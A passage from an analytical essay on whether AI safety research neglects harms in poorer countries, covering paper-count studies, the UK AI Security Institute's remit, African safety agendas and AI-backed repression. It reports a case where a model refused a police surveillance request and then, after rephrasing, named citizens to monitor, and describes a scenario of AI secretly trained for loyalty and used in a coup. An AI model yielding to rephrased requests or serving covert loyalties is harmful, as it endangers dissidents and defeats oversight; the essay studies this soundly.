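| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), when it overtook ethics. The share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people stayed at about 11 percent. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 safety or ethics papers that focused on race, only 3 used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm. Silva and Oduro had stated in advance what they expected to find and which results would contradict their expectations.

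They also checked the classifications by having a second language model, from Google's Gemma family, repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on 98 percent of first-stage decisions about which papers to keep, and on 85 percent of decisions about which candidates to confirm. Because most candidates passed, the models would often have agreed on confirmations by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers then judged 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels in 96. The total of 2,182 is therefore a reasonable estimate but not an exact count.

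The 11 percent figure depends partly on a coding rule. The model did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it referred only to catastrophic risk or to "harmful content" in general. A paper on preventing a pandemic that might kill millions could therefore fall in the other 89 percent. The figure is good evidence that safety papers seldom mention particular victims, but not that their writers are indifferent to people.

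The definition of safety matters even more. Silva and Oduro took theirs from company frameworks and the field's research agendas, and it covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a problem of frontier safety. Race is therefore nearly absent from safety papers partly because of how they sorted the papers. They acknowledge this and rely on the count of 3 in 254, which depends on each paper's vocabulary, not its category. That is a better test, though someone who studies racial bias may call it "bias" because that is the usual word.

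A different definition of safety would change the totals a great deal. Silva and Oduro compared their results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences and counted robustness as safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. The studies agreed much more about ethics, where the figure was 81 percent.

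The study measured race more carefully than geography. It did not record which countries safety papers discussed, so it can't show whether any of them examined Ethiopia or Myanmar. Its 19 safety topics also did not include repression. The study would probably have classified a paper on that subject as ethics, under surveillance and policing, a topic with only 27 papers.

### Twenty-eight papers on catastrophe

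The result that should worry defenders most is about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, had one of these as their main topic:

- **Scheming and deception**, in which a model hides its aims: 14 papers.
- **Dangerous-capability evaluations**, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm: 11 papers.
- **Control**, or keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned: 2 papers.
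- **Biorisk**, the danger of engineered disease: 1 paper.

According to the defence, the field set regional harms aside so that its few researchers could work on extinction and other catastrophes. A field that did this should have produced a lot of research on catastrophes. If it produced only 28 papers in six years, people in Ethiopia and Myanmar went without its help for little benefit to humanity as a whole.

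The share of research that serves to prevent catastrophe depends on how many topics like interpretability and scalable oversight one counts. Someone who works on interpretability studies what happens inside a model, and may hope to catch a future system plotting against its users even if the abstract describes a small experiment on a harmless model. Scalable oversight, which concerns supervising AI whose work people can't easily check, is even more closely connected to the field's original fears.

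| Topics counted as work on catastrophe | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| The four topics above | 28 | 1.3% |
| Adding scalable oversight | 141 | 6.5% |
| Adding monitoring, theory of agents, and models trained to misbehave for study | 199 | 9.1% |
| Adding interpretability | 960 | 44.0% |
| Adding red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and alignment training | 1,780 | 81.6% |

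A defender who prefers the last row can say that the field has worked hard on the problem it chose, but can't easily also say that hardly anyone works on it, especially since more than half of all the safety papers appeared in 2025. A defender who prefers the first row can still call catastrophe neglected, but has to explain what the other 2,154 papers were for. The truth is probably between the two rows, since many interpretability papers would be just as useful to a company that only wanted a more reliable product.

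The count of 28 is also unreliable. The model gave each paper one main topic, so an experiment that used red-teaming to look for deception might count only as red-teaming. The two language models disagreed about the broad topic group for 15 percent of the papers they both classified, and even a small error rate among 2,182 papers could double the count. More importantly, Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints, industry reports and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Tests for dangerous capabilities are the kind of work a laboratory would publish in its own report or submit to a benchmark track.

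The study doesn't prove that the field abandoned work on catastrophic risks, but it does mean that the field's defenders have to show where the missing research is. Their case would be much stronger if they counted the reports and preprints instead of just saying they exist.

### A broader literature under the same name

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review that used a wider definition of safety, gave a different picture of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", then added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. They read the resulting 2,783 candidates and kept 383. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro measured.

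Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as blurred pictures that cause an image classifier to fail. Others dealt with hostile attacks, changing environments, poorly specified goals and systems that nobody can monitor. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly, and they fell within the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour. They conclude that AI safety continues an older engineering tradition, like the work that makes aircraft reliable, and that people are wrong to identify it mainly with extinction.

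This fairly corrects the view that every safety researcher is preoccupied with superintelligence, but it supports the defence less than it seems to. An engineer who makes a classifier resistant to blurred images may never have heard the argument for putting extinction first, in which case they can't have set regional harms aside because of it. The eight categories are also technical. They include violations of privacy and of ethical principles, but none covers what a government might do with a system that works perfectly.

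The review's selection rules made regional research harder to find. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose contribution was specific to a very particular application and offered no general lesson for AI safety. That is sensible in a survey of methods, but it could easily exclude a study of one welfare system in one country. They also left out most preprints and the discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they describe as central to certain safety communities. Those sources would be a good place to start looking for a written argument against working on regional harms.

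Although the two studies define safety very differently, both found few papers that deal with catastrophe directly. Silva and Oduro also found that interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, while research on attacking, testing and restraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. They connect the change with the spread of chatbots. The 2020 figures come from only 34 papers, but the shift is what one would expect if researchers were responding to new products, new problems and what conferences would accept, rather than working from a ranking of the world's dangers.

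Ordinary papers therefore provide little evidence of a deliberate choice. Nobody expects a study of a model's internal features to explain why it isn't about machine translation in Tigrinya. Researchers can reasonably leave that explanation to the field's agendas, provided that somebody keeps the agendas up to date. In February 2018, when the safety literature was tiny, Brundage and colleagues explained why they had left out algorithmic bias. Most researchers who now benefit from that division of labour have probably never had to defend it.

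## Do other fields cover the harms that were set aside?

Brundage and colleagues left algorithmic bias to other researchers in 2018 on the grounds that those researchers were already working on it. In 2025 the British government relied on much the same claim when it narrowed the work of a public institute. A minister named the programmes that would deal with the rest, so anyone can look up what they did.

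### A minister's answer

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore all of them, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the Institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

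The press release did not indicate who would deal with bias instead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, immediately raised this with The Independent. In *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed, including some the government had promised to tackle through its own AI institute, and that it was unclear whether there was "still a plan to meaningfully address them".

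Kyle (2025) answered ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology, writing that "those matters are being addressed by my Department". He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which paid for research on bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning services that check whether an AI system is trustworthy. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote more briefly, "My department addresses these issues in other places."

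This is a very clear case of deliberate prioritization. Kyle considered bias, put it outside the Institute's scope and gave a reason that others could check. But the reason was incomplete from the beginning, because neither programme deals with freedom of speech.

### What became of the two programmes

Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023. The Challenge divided a little over £465,000 among four projects, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). It ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle told Parliament about it.

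The projects did useful work. The company Coefficient Systems gave nine language models almost identical CVs with different names and asked them to rank the candidates. One model ranked Black candidates higher for a job in human resources and Asian candidates higher for one in software engineering. A team at King's College London found that a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients performed worse for people with short medical records, including emergency admissions. The team redesigned the model to fix this. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in software that predicts how its students will do.

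Only the project at the Alan Turing Institute touched on the Global South. Its researchers tested FinBERT, a model that classifies the sentiment of financial text, on material about the Global North and the Global South. They found no significant gap between the two, although the model was inconsistent on real news. This result is mildly reassuring about one financial tool, but it has little bearing on whether a lender in Kampala is turning people away unfairly.

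DSIT reported that all four teams found some bias in the systems they examined, which suggests there is much more to find. It also described obstacles that a bigger budget would not remove. To detect bias, a company usually needs to know its users' race, sex or age, which may be legally or ethically difficult to collect. Some corrections for bias give extra weight to disadvantaged groups, which a court might treat as positive discrimination.

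The assurance work has continued, but the largest new commitments are for a different problem. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to help identify and address "the risks posed by high-capability AI systems". In January 2026, DSIT's procurement notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) recorded a four-year, £10.5 million contract for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to run a new centre, which NPL calls a cornerstone of the fund. The contract is worth more than twenty times the whole Fairness Innovation Challenge. The contract description mentions "highly capable AI systems" but not bias, although nothing in it prevents the centre from measuring bias in those systems.

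The AI Security Institute is also involved in this work. The trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, names the Institute and NPL as the two bodies that anchor its innovation and measurement side. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the fund as working alongside the Institute's efforts on advanced security risks. Kyle had presented assurance as one of the areas where the government would handle what the Institute did not. By 2026, the Institute was also helping to shape the assurance programme, and the programme's priorities were similar to its own.

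Then, in July 2026, the government broke up the department that Kyle had said was addressing these issues. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the culture department took over online safety and misinformation. That leaves a department responsible for questions of speech, but the fact sheet doesn't name one for bias in AI. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still described the Institute's remit as security research. They want it to support Britain's assurance industry, which they write would take a conscious political decision to widen its mandate.

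Birtwistle's doubts were reasonable, because one of the two programmes Kyle cited was about to end and the new money in the other went mainly towards highly capable systems. Still, some people in Britain do deal with biased software. The country has an Equality Act, and both its equality regulator and its data protection regulator supported the Challenge. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies that provide AI assurance and estimates that they employ 12,500 people, about eleven times the 1,100 that 80,000 Hours cites for work on existential risk from AI.

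However, the comparison overstates how well the assurance industry covers these harms. Those 12,500 people check what their customers pay them to check, which may be security or legal compliance, and the woman whose benefits an automated system has stopped isn't a customer. The roadmap also cites research suggesting that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

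Kyle was responding on behalf of Britain, and he did not say in his letter who would look after people in other countries. Anyone who argues that other fields cover regional harms needs evidence from another source.

### How far AI ethics reaches

Most defenders would look first to the AI ethics literature, which covers many of the harms that Orembo and other critics describe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the ethics and safety literatures and found that only ethics papers discussed how to involve the people a system affects in its design, or what to do when someone has no way to challenge an automated decision. Ethics papers also paid much more attention to working conditions and the environment.

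But the field has studied them mainly in rich countries. For *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri and colleagues examined 128 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, one of the two main AI ethics conferences. They reported that 84 percent of the papers drew only on people in Western countries, and 63 percent only on people in the United States. The title refers to an old complaint that psychology's experimental subjects are mostly Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD).

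Silva and Oduro's study of conference papers gives a more recent figure, though it measures something different. Of the 4,226 ethics papers they identified from 2020 to 2025, 42 (1 percent) had Global South or decolonial perspectives as their main subject, although most people live in the Global South.

The true share is certainly higher, because each paper received only one main label. A study of facial recognition in Uganda would probably have been labeled surveillance and policing, and a study of a Kenyan lending app finance or fairness. If four such papers were filed under other labels for every one counted, the total would be 210, or 5 percent. The count also leaves out reports and policy papers, where a lot of regional work appears. So 42 is a poor estimate of how much research exists, but good evidence that the Global South is a minor subject at the conferences where AI ethics researchers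 build their careers.

Research done elsewhere can still be useful. An official in Accra could borrow a method developed in Amsterdam for explaining a welfare decision to the person it affects. The remedy transfers less well. An explanation helps a claimant in the Netherlands partly because she can take it to a court or a newspaper, and Orembo complained that designers assume those institutions exist everywhere.

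### The people already working there

Some of the researchers best placed to study these harms belong to neither AI ethics nor AI safety as members of those fields usually define them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 contributors from 14 institutions, including Research ICT Africa, the University of Cape Town and Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology. One contributor, Cecil Abungu, also worked on the papers about highly capable AI and African safety evaluations. The paper's definition of AI safety includes existential risk as well as bias, job losses and electronic waste, which largely removes the dispute over which field is responsible for which harm.

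Their survey of what governments and others are doing draws on the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the results are discouraging. The index covered 138 countries and recorded three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. Of the 41 African countries in the index, 11 showed at least one kind of activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI, and only Kenya showed all three. The index recorded none in the other 30. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute.

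The index probably understates the work on regional harms, since safety, accuracy and reliability is only one of the 19 areas it covers. A country could have a busy data protection authority and still score nothing in this area. But the threshold for counting as activity is low. Segun and colleagues count Kenya's digital masterplan partly because it calls for a future AI strategy that would ensure safety, which doesn't protect anyone yet.

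Human rights bodies cover some of these harms. Morocco's National Human Rights Council published a report on AI and digital citizenship and set up a scientific committee to carry out its recommendations. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda have objected to facial recognition cameras, and Research ICT Africa has studied how AI affects elections and violence against women. Scholars of authoritarian rule also contribute. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, for example, describes the international surveillance trade. These groups know a great deal about particular governments, but few of them can find out what an unreleased model can do.

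Development funders could help to close that gap. A staff member of Canada's International Development Research Centre, which runs the AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development) programme with the British government, contributed to the African agenda. But Segun and colleagues observe that governments and development partners prioritise using AI to speed up development. A donor who pays for an AI tool in a rural clinic may not pay anyone to study how it fails. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to spend $50 million on such tools, roughly 80 times the Fairness Innovation Challenge's budget for studying bias in Britain.

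African groups are also held back by limited computing power. Segun and colleagues report that the continent hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 percent of its data centres. This makes it hard to run the large automated tests that are a core part of many safety institutes' work.

Access to the models may be even harder to get than computers. The UK's Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on goodwill. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked frontier laboratories to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The Institute regained access after 17 days. A research group in Nairobi can't count on getting access if the best-known safety institute in the world can lose it at another government's request.

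### Whether the findings travel

Even a sensible division of labour fails if each side doesn't learn what the other has found. If a linguist in Addis Ababa discovers that a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Amharic, somebody at the laboratory that trained the model has to hear about it. Two studies offer indirect evidence on how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers exchange findings like this.

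Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within a single community.

That figure makes the divide look sharper than it is. Roytburg and Miller classified an author's work as mixed if it matched any keywords from both communities, and 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network met that test. Some of them may only have used a word from the other side's vocabulary. Still, the two communities don't look completely separate when half the authors have at least some contact with both subjects.

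Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general, with a few prolific people connecting everybody. Their distance measurements are better evidence of a separation, which is real but moderate. In the actual network, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 percent in the shuffled network.

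A researcher can learn from a paper without writing one with its author. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of 3,555 papers, first released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring whether ethics and safety researchers read each other's work. They found that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field. Papers that do mention it usually do so in passing. They classed 95.4 percent of all the papers as disengaged and found only 59 that seriously tried to connect the two fields' problems.

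A language model made these judgements, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers themselves. At first they agreed with it only moderately, scoring 0.48 on how much a paper engages with the other field and 0.38 on how far it combines the two, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the later scores overstate how well the model would agree with someone who hadn't seen its reasoning. Errors in the model's judgements could change the count of 59 considerably, but they would have to be enormous to overturn the finding that most papers ignore the other field.

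Safety papers are more likely to mention ethics than ethics papers are to mention safety, which is evidence against blaming the silence between the fields entirely on safety papers. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, though only 1.5 percent of them did.

The lack of exchange between the two fields is harmful because they have problems in common. Researchers in both study benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to, and want to know where a model's training data came from. They also study distribution shift, which happens when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Safety researchers worry that the system will perform worse, and ethics researchers that it will become unfair. A triage model trained on American hospital records and used in Rwanda could easily do both, which makes regional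 harms a natural subject for joint work.

There is little sign of such work so far. About 20 percent of the disengaged papers address robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 connecting papers do. Most of the exchange between the fields concerns values and governance, and it does not extend to engineering.

### Covered, thinly covered and unclaimed

The claim that other fields have regional harms in hand is true of some harms and false of others.

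Other fields cover discrimination by AI systems in rich countries. Thousands of research papers and two established conferences address it, and there are laws against it and regulators to enforce them. The work is far from finished, as all four teams in the Fairness Innovation Challenge found, but an alignment researcher can defensibly leave a biased British hiring tool to other people.

Other organisations measure several harms in the Global South but do much less to remedy them. The International Monetary Fund estimates how many jobs AI could disrupt, and a United Nations institute tracks electronic waste, which reached a record 62 million tonnes in 2022. Yet only 11 African countries have a law or national policy on electronic waste. These problems don't obviously need AI safety researchers, because the shortage is of money and enforcement, and understanding neural networks gives no special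 advantage in running a recycling scheme.

Other fields have done little work on language and moderation failures. Segun and colleagues report that in 2020 Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts 77 percent of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. It also missed hate speech during the war in Tigray. They propose an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. People who evaluate frontier models already know how to build such tests, so a small number of them could make a large difference.

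AI-backed repression is thinly covered in a different way, because many people follow it but few understand both a Regime and AI. For example, an activist in Kampala knows where the cameras are and whom the police arrest, while an engineer in San Francisco knows what next year's model could do with the footage. Someone who could combine the two would be doing much more neglected work than the total number of people following the issue suggests.

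Neither field appears to be responsible for studying how safeguards interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic research on this, including on who bears the harm. Toxicity filters that can harm speakers of African American English are an example of the problem. Each field can assume the other will handle it, since one designs most of the safeguards and the other studies most of the people harmed.

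The other job is to test frontier models for severe harm under the conditions of poorer countries. Ireri and colleagues have proposed criteria for choosing which risks to test in Africa. But the UK's Institute exists to protect Britain, and AI ethics researchers rarely get to examine a model before its release. The African researchers who know the clinics and power grids lack the computers and model access to run the tests themselves.

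## Can AI-backed repression in one country become a global catastrophe?

Authoritarian misuse is the critics' main example of a regional harm that could threaten everyone. A pathway from a surveillance system in Bamako or Yangon to the future of the whole world could have four links:

- **Detection:** a regime uses AI to find opponents early and to frighten other people out of joining them.
- **Fewer helpers:** it automates work that police, censors and soldiers used to do, so it depends on the loyalty of fewer people.
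- **Entrenchment:** its rule becomes very hard to reverse, because protests and mutinies no longer threaten it.
- **Global reach:** the same kind of rule spreads to most of humanity, or the regime becomes strong enough to dictate to everybody else.

The table gives invented probabilities for a small state and a great power. Each figure is the chance that a link holds if all the links above it have held, so multiplying the figures for each state gives the chance of the whole chain for that state.

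| Link | Small state | Great power |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 80% | 80% |
| Fewer helpers | 30% | 30% |
| Entrenchment | 50% | 50% |
| Global reach | 0.1% | 10% |
| Whole chain | 0.012% | 1.2% |

Both regimes have a 12 percent chance of entrenching themselves, and their citizens are equally badly off. The great power is 100 times as dangerous to the world only because its figure for global reach is higher. If their fates were independent, thirty small states would together pose a risk of about 0.36 percent, less than a third of the great power's.

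Better evidence about surveillance would change these results little. If detection were certain to work, the risk would rise by only a quarter. If it were also certain that the regime would need fewer helpers and become entrenched, the risk would rise about eightfold. Global reach is a larger source of uncertainty, because a reasonable person could be unsure about it by a factor of 100, but most of the evidence is about detection.

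### Finding opponents

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the most careful study of detection, Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether facial recognition helps local governments in China suppress unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

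When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest might not have caused the increase, since fast-growing cities, for example, might have both more protests and bigger police budgets. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with unrest elsewhere in the country on the same day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

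It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because agencies buy most where they have had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by comparing how prefectures responded to weather that favours unrest. Such weather usually brought more protests, but the increase was about a quarter smaller where security agencies' stock of facial recognition was one standard deviation larger. Where the agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the increase was smaller by half or more. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies. This last result makes it less likely that well-run local government explains the smaller increase in protests.

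This is good evidence that facial recognition suppresses some unrest, though the estimate of a quarter is imprecise and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in some versions of the analysis. The evidence also concerns local events, most of which posed no danger to the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability is mainly due to AI.

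Language models can read what people write and draft files on them, which facial recognition can't do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found on its platform between January and July 2026. In one, an Iranian unit used the company's model, Claude, to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In another, a user linked to the Chinese police asked for a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be interrogated, closely monitored or stopped from filing petitions.

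According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target. *From Democracies to Autocracies* likewise concludes that AI doesn't originate authoritarian practices. But a large enough fall in cost could eventually change the targets too. Police who need five officers to follow one person will follow the leaders of a movement, but if following someone costs a few cents, they can follow everyone who ever shared a leader's post.

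Company reports are weaker evidence than the Chinese study. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and could see only how people used its own model, so it seldom knows what happened to the people in the files. Some operations seem to have achieved nothing. A Kenyan operator had Claude write batches of posts, many of them praising a cabinet minister, but Anthropic judged that the campaign failed to reach any real people. It also found no evidence that the Kenyan government was involved. The reports show that several governments now use language models to watch dissidents, but not how much more dissent they suppress as a result.

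### Needing fewer people

A ruler who wants to arrest 10,000 people needs others willing to identify, round up and guard them. Caplan and Dafoe saw this dependence as a weakness of dictatorships, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the idea in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups.

Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. At present, anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country needs many people to cooperate, which limits how abhorrent the project can be. She expects this limit to disappear once AI systems can do the work. In one of her examples, the head of an AI company secretly has its systems trained to be loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. The government and the army later buy the systems, and he uses them to take over. In her other example, a head of state openly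 insists on systems that are loyal to him and not to the law, and then cancels an election. Some of the officials who would have objected have already lost their jobs to AI.

No country's AI-backed repression has become a global catastrophe yet, but some governments already need fewer people for policing and surveillance. A year after Chinese police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. Anthropic reports that a Chinese operation collecting intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts but has shrunk to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

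In the most striking case, one consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice on a different SIM card, flag people who use encryption and infer that a secret meeting has taken place. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court-order check removed from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number.

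A team of engineers would probably have built the same platform more slowly, and any of them might have refused, leaked the plans or asked about the court orders. The intelligence service needed only one willing person. Anthropic banned the account, but the service still runs the platform on its own computers with other models.

However, all these cases involve office work. The Malian state still needs police officers to make arrests and soldiers who won't change sides. Hadshar herself says that if AI stopped improving now, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. The Malian platform is a step in the direction she fears, but her argument depends on machines that can replace most of a government's workforce, including its soldiers and police.

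### Staying in power

80,000 Hours' problem profile *Extreme power concentration* gives three reasons why such a regime could last indefinitely. If AI does all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their power. A government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently after the dictator dies. And a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

No one can yet test these arguments, because they are about a future technology. The point about foreign enemies also assumes that the regime already has global reach, so it can't help explain how a regime in one country becomes entrenched. The point about strikes is plausible only once automation is almost complete. A country that imports its AI might reach that stage late, and a foreign supplier of chips or software could then bring down the country's government more easily than its citizens could.

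The claim about dictators' deaths deserves more attention because succession is a dangerous moment for an autocracy. An operator in Iran used Claude to help clone the voices of three Iranian writers and to prepare propaganda for the Supreme Leader's succession. This might help a regime get through a difficult month, but that is very different from fixing its values for a thousand years.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that when autocracies and weak democracies bought Chinese surveillance technology during unrest, their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The technology may not have caused this, because a president who has decided to crush the opposition will probably buy cameras and pack the courts in the same year. The data also cover only 2008 to 2021, far too short a period to show that any government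 has become impossible to remove.

### Reaching the rest of the world

The same study is the best source on whether AI-backed repression spreads. Beraja and colleagues searched company announcements and news reports and found 1,636 deals in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance technology from China, and more so in years of unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, which suggests they specifically wanted surveillance. Such governments were not especially likely to buy it from the United States. The figures probably miss sales that both sides kept secret, and they count deals without showing their size or whether the equipment worked.

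Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than autocracies and weak democracies did, averaging 18.2 deals per country against 8.5. Electoral institutions did not decline in the mature democracies that bought it from China. So the technology does not turn a country into a dictatorship by itself. It seems to help rulers who already face few checks, which limits how far autocratic rule can spread with the equipment.

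If AI-backed repression did spread to 100 countries, there would be 100 governments with separate armies and many reasons to quarrel, and any of them might shelter another's exiles. 80,000 Hours notes that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Even more autocracies would be a disaster for the people living in them, but an existential catastrophe only if the regimes were permanent, so the question is again whether they could entrench themselves.

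Repression already crosses borders in a more limited way. A Chinese state security bureau used Claude to prepare a profile of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, including its gathering point and route. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur military units. Exiles have good reason to fear this, but a government that can watch a march in Vancouver is still far from able to govern Canada.

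The other way to get global reach is for one regime to overpower the rest. 80,000 Hours describes how a country or company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI could grow faster than everybody else until it held more than 99 percent of the world's resources. It might instead use a huge advantage in skilled AI labour to persuade other governments to give up power, or to build an army in secret. 80,000 Hours calls these routes quite speculative and offers no data for them. All of them begin with a lead in frontier AI, which rules out Mali and nearly every other country that the critics want the field to study, with the obvious exception of China.

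### Contributing without starting it

Critics can also make a weaker claim that this objection does not refute. Even if a small repressive state never threatens the world on its own, it could help a more powerful state do so by serving as a testing ground, a market or an ally.

Suppose, in the invented figures, that help from client states raises the great power's chance of global reach from 10 to 11 percent. The risk from its whole chain then rises from 1.2 to 1.32 percent, an increase as large as the direct risk from ten small states combined. Someone who looked only at what each small state could do alone would miss most of the danger from it.

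There is good evidence that repression can serve as a testing ground. Beraja and colleagues followed companies in China that won their first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years these companies were producing about 49 percent more software, with increases in both commercial and government products. They were also three times as likely to start exporting. Such contracts can give a company money and access to large amounts of police data, both of which help it build better AI.

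But the testing ground in this case was China itself. To argue that client states serve the same purpose, one would have to show that Chinese companies learn or earn a lot from them, and the contract counts offer little evidence of that. The 250 export deals took place over 14 years, while Chinese security agencies signed 28,023 domestic contracts in a shorter period. The comparison could be misleading, because a system for a whole foreign capital may be worth hundreds of small local contracts. Still, China's surveillance industry would probably do well without customers in Africa.

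As for allies, one of Anthropic's cases shows how a regime might help others like it. The company linked an influence operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council as though they were independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. The operator also compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct there and on 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic couldn't confirm that anyone delivered the testimony. If several governments did this successfully, international criticism would become less useful to dissidents everywhere. That would be a loss, but it would fall far short of helping someone to rule the world.

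The weaker claim is therefore easier to believe than the full chain but harder to measure. To study it, researchers would need to focus less on a small state's own stability and more on what the state supplies to a great power, such as data, money, votes and bases, and whether the great power could get these things elsewhere.

### A scenario set in the United States

The safety field has its own account of how AI could lead to tyranny. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, even fewer of them full time. In September 2025 it knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. It acknowledges that many people in governments, courts and universities work on power concentration in general, but that few of them focus on AI.

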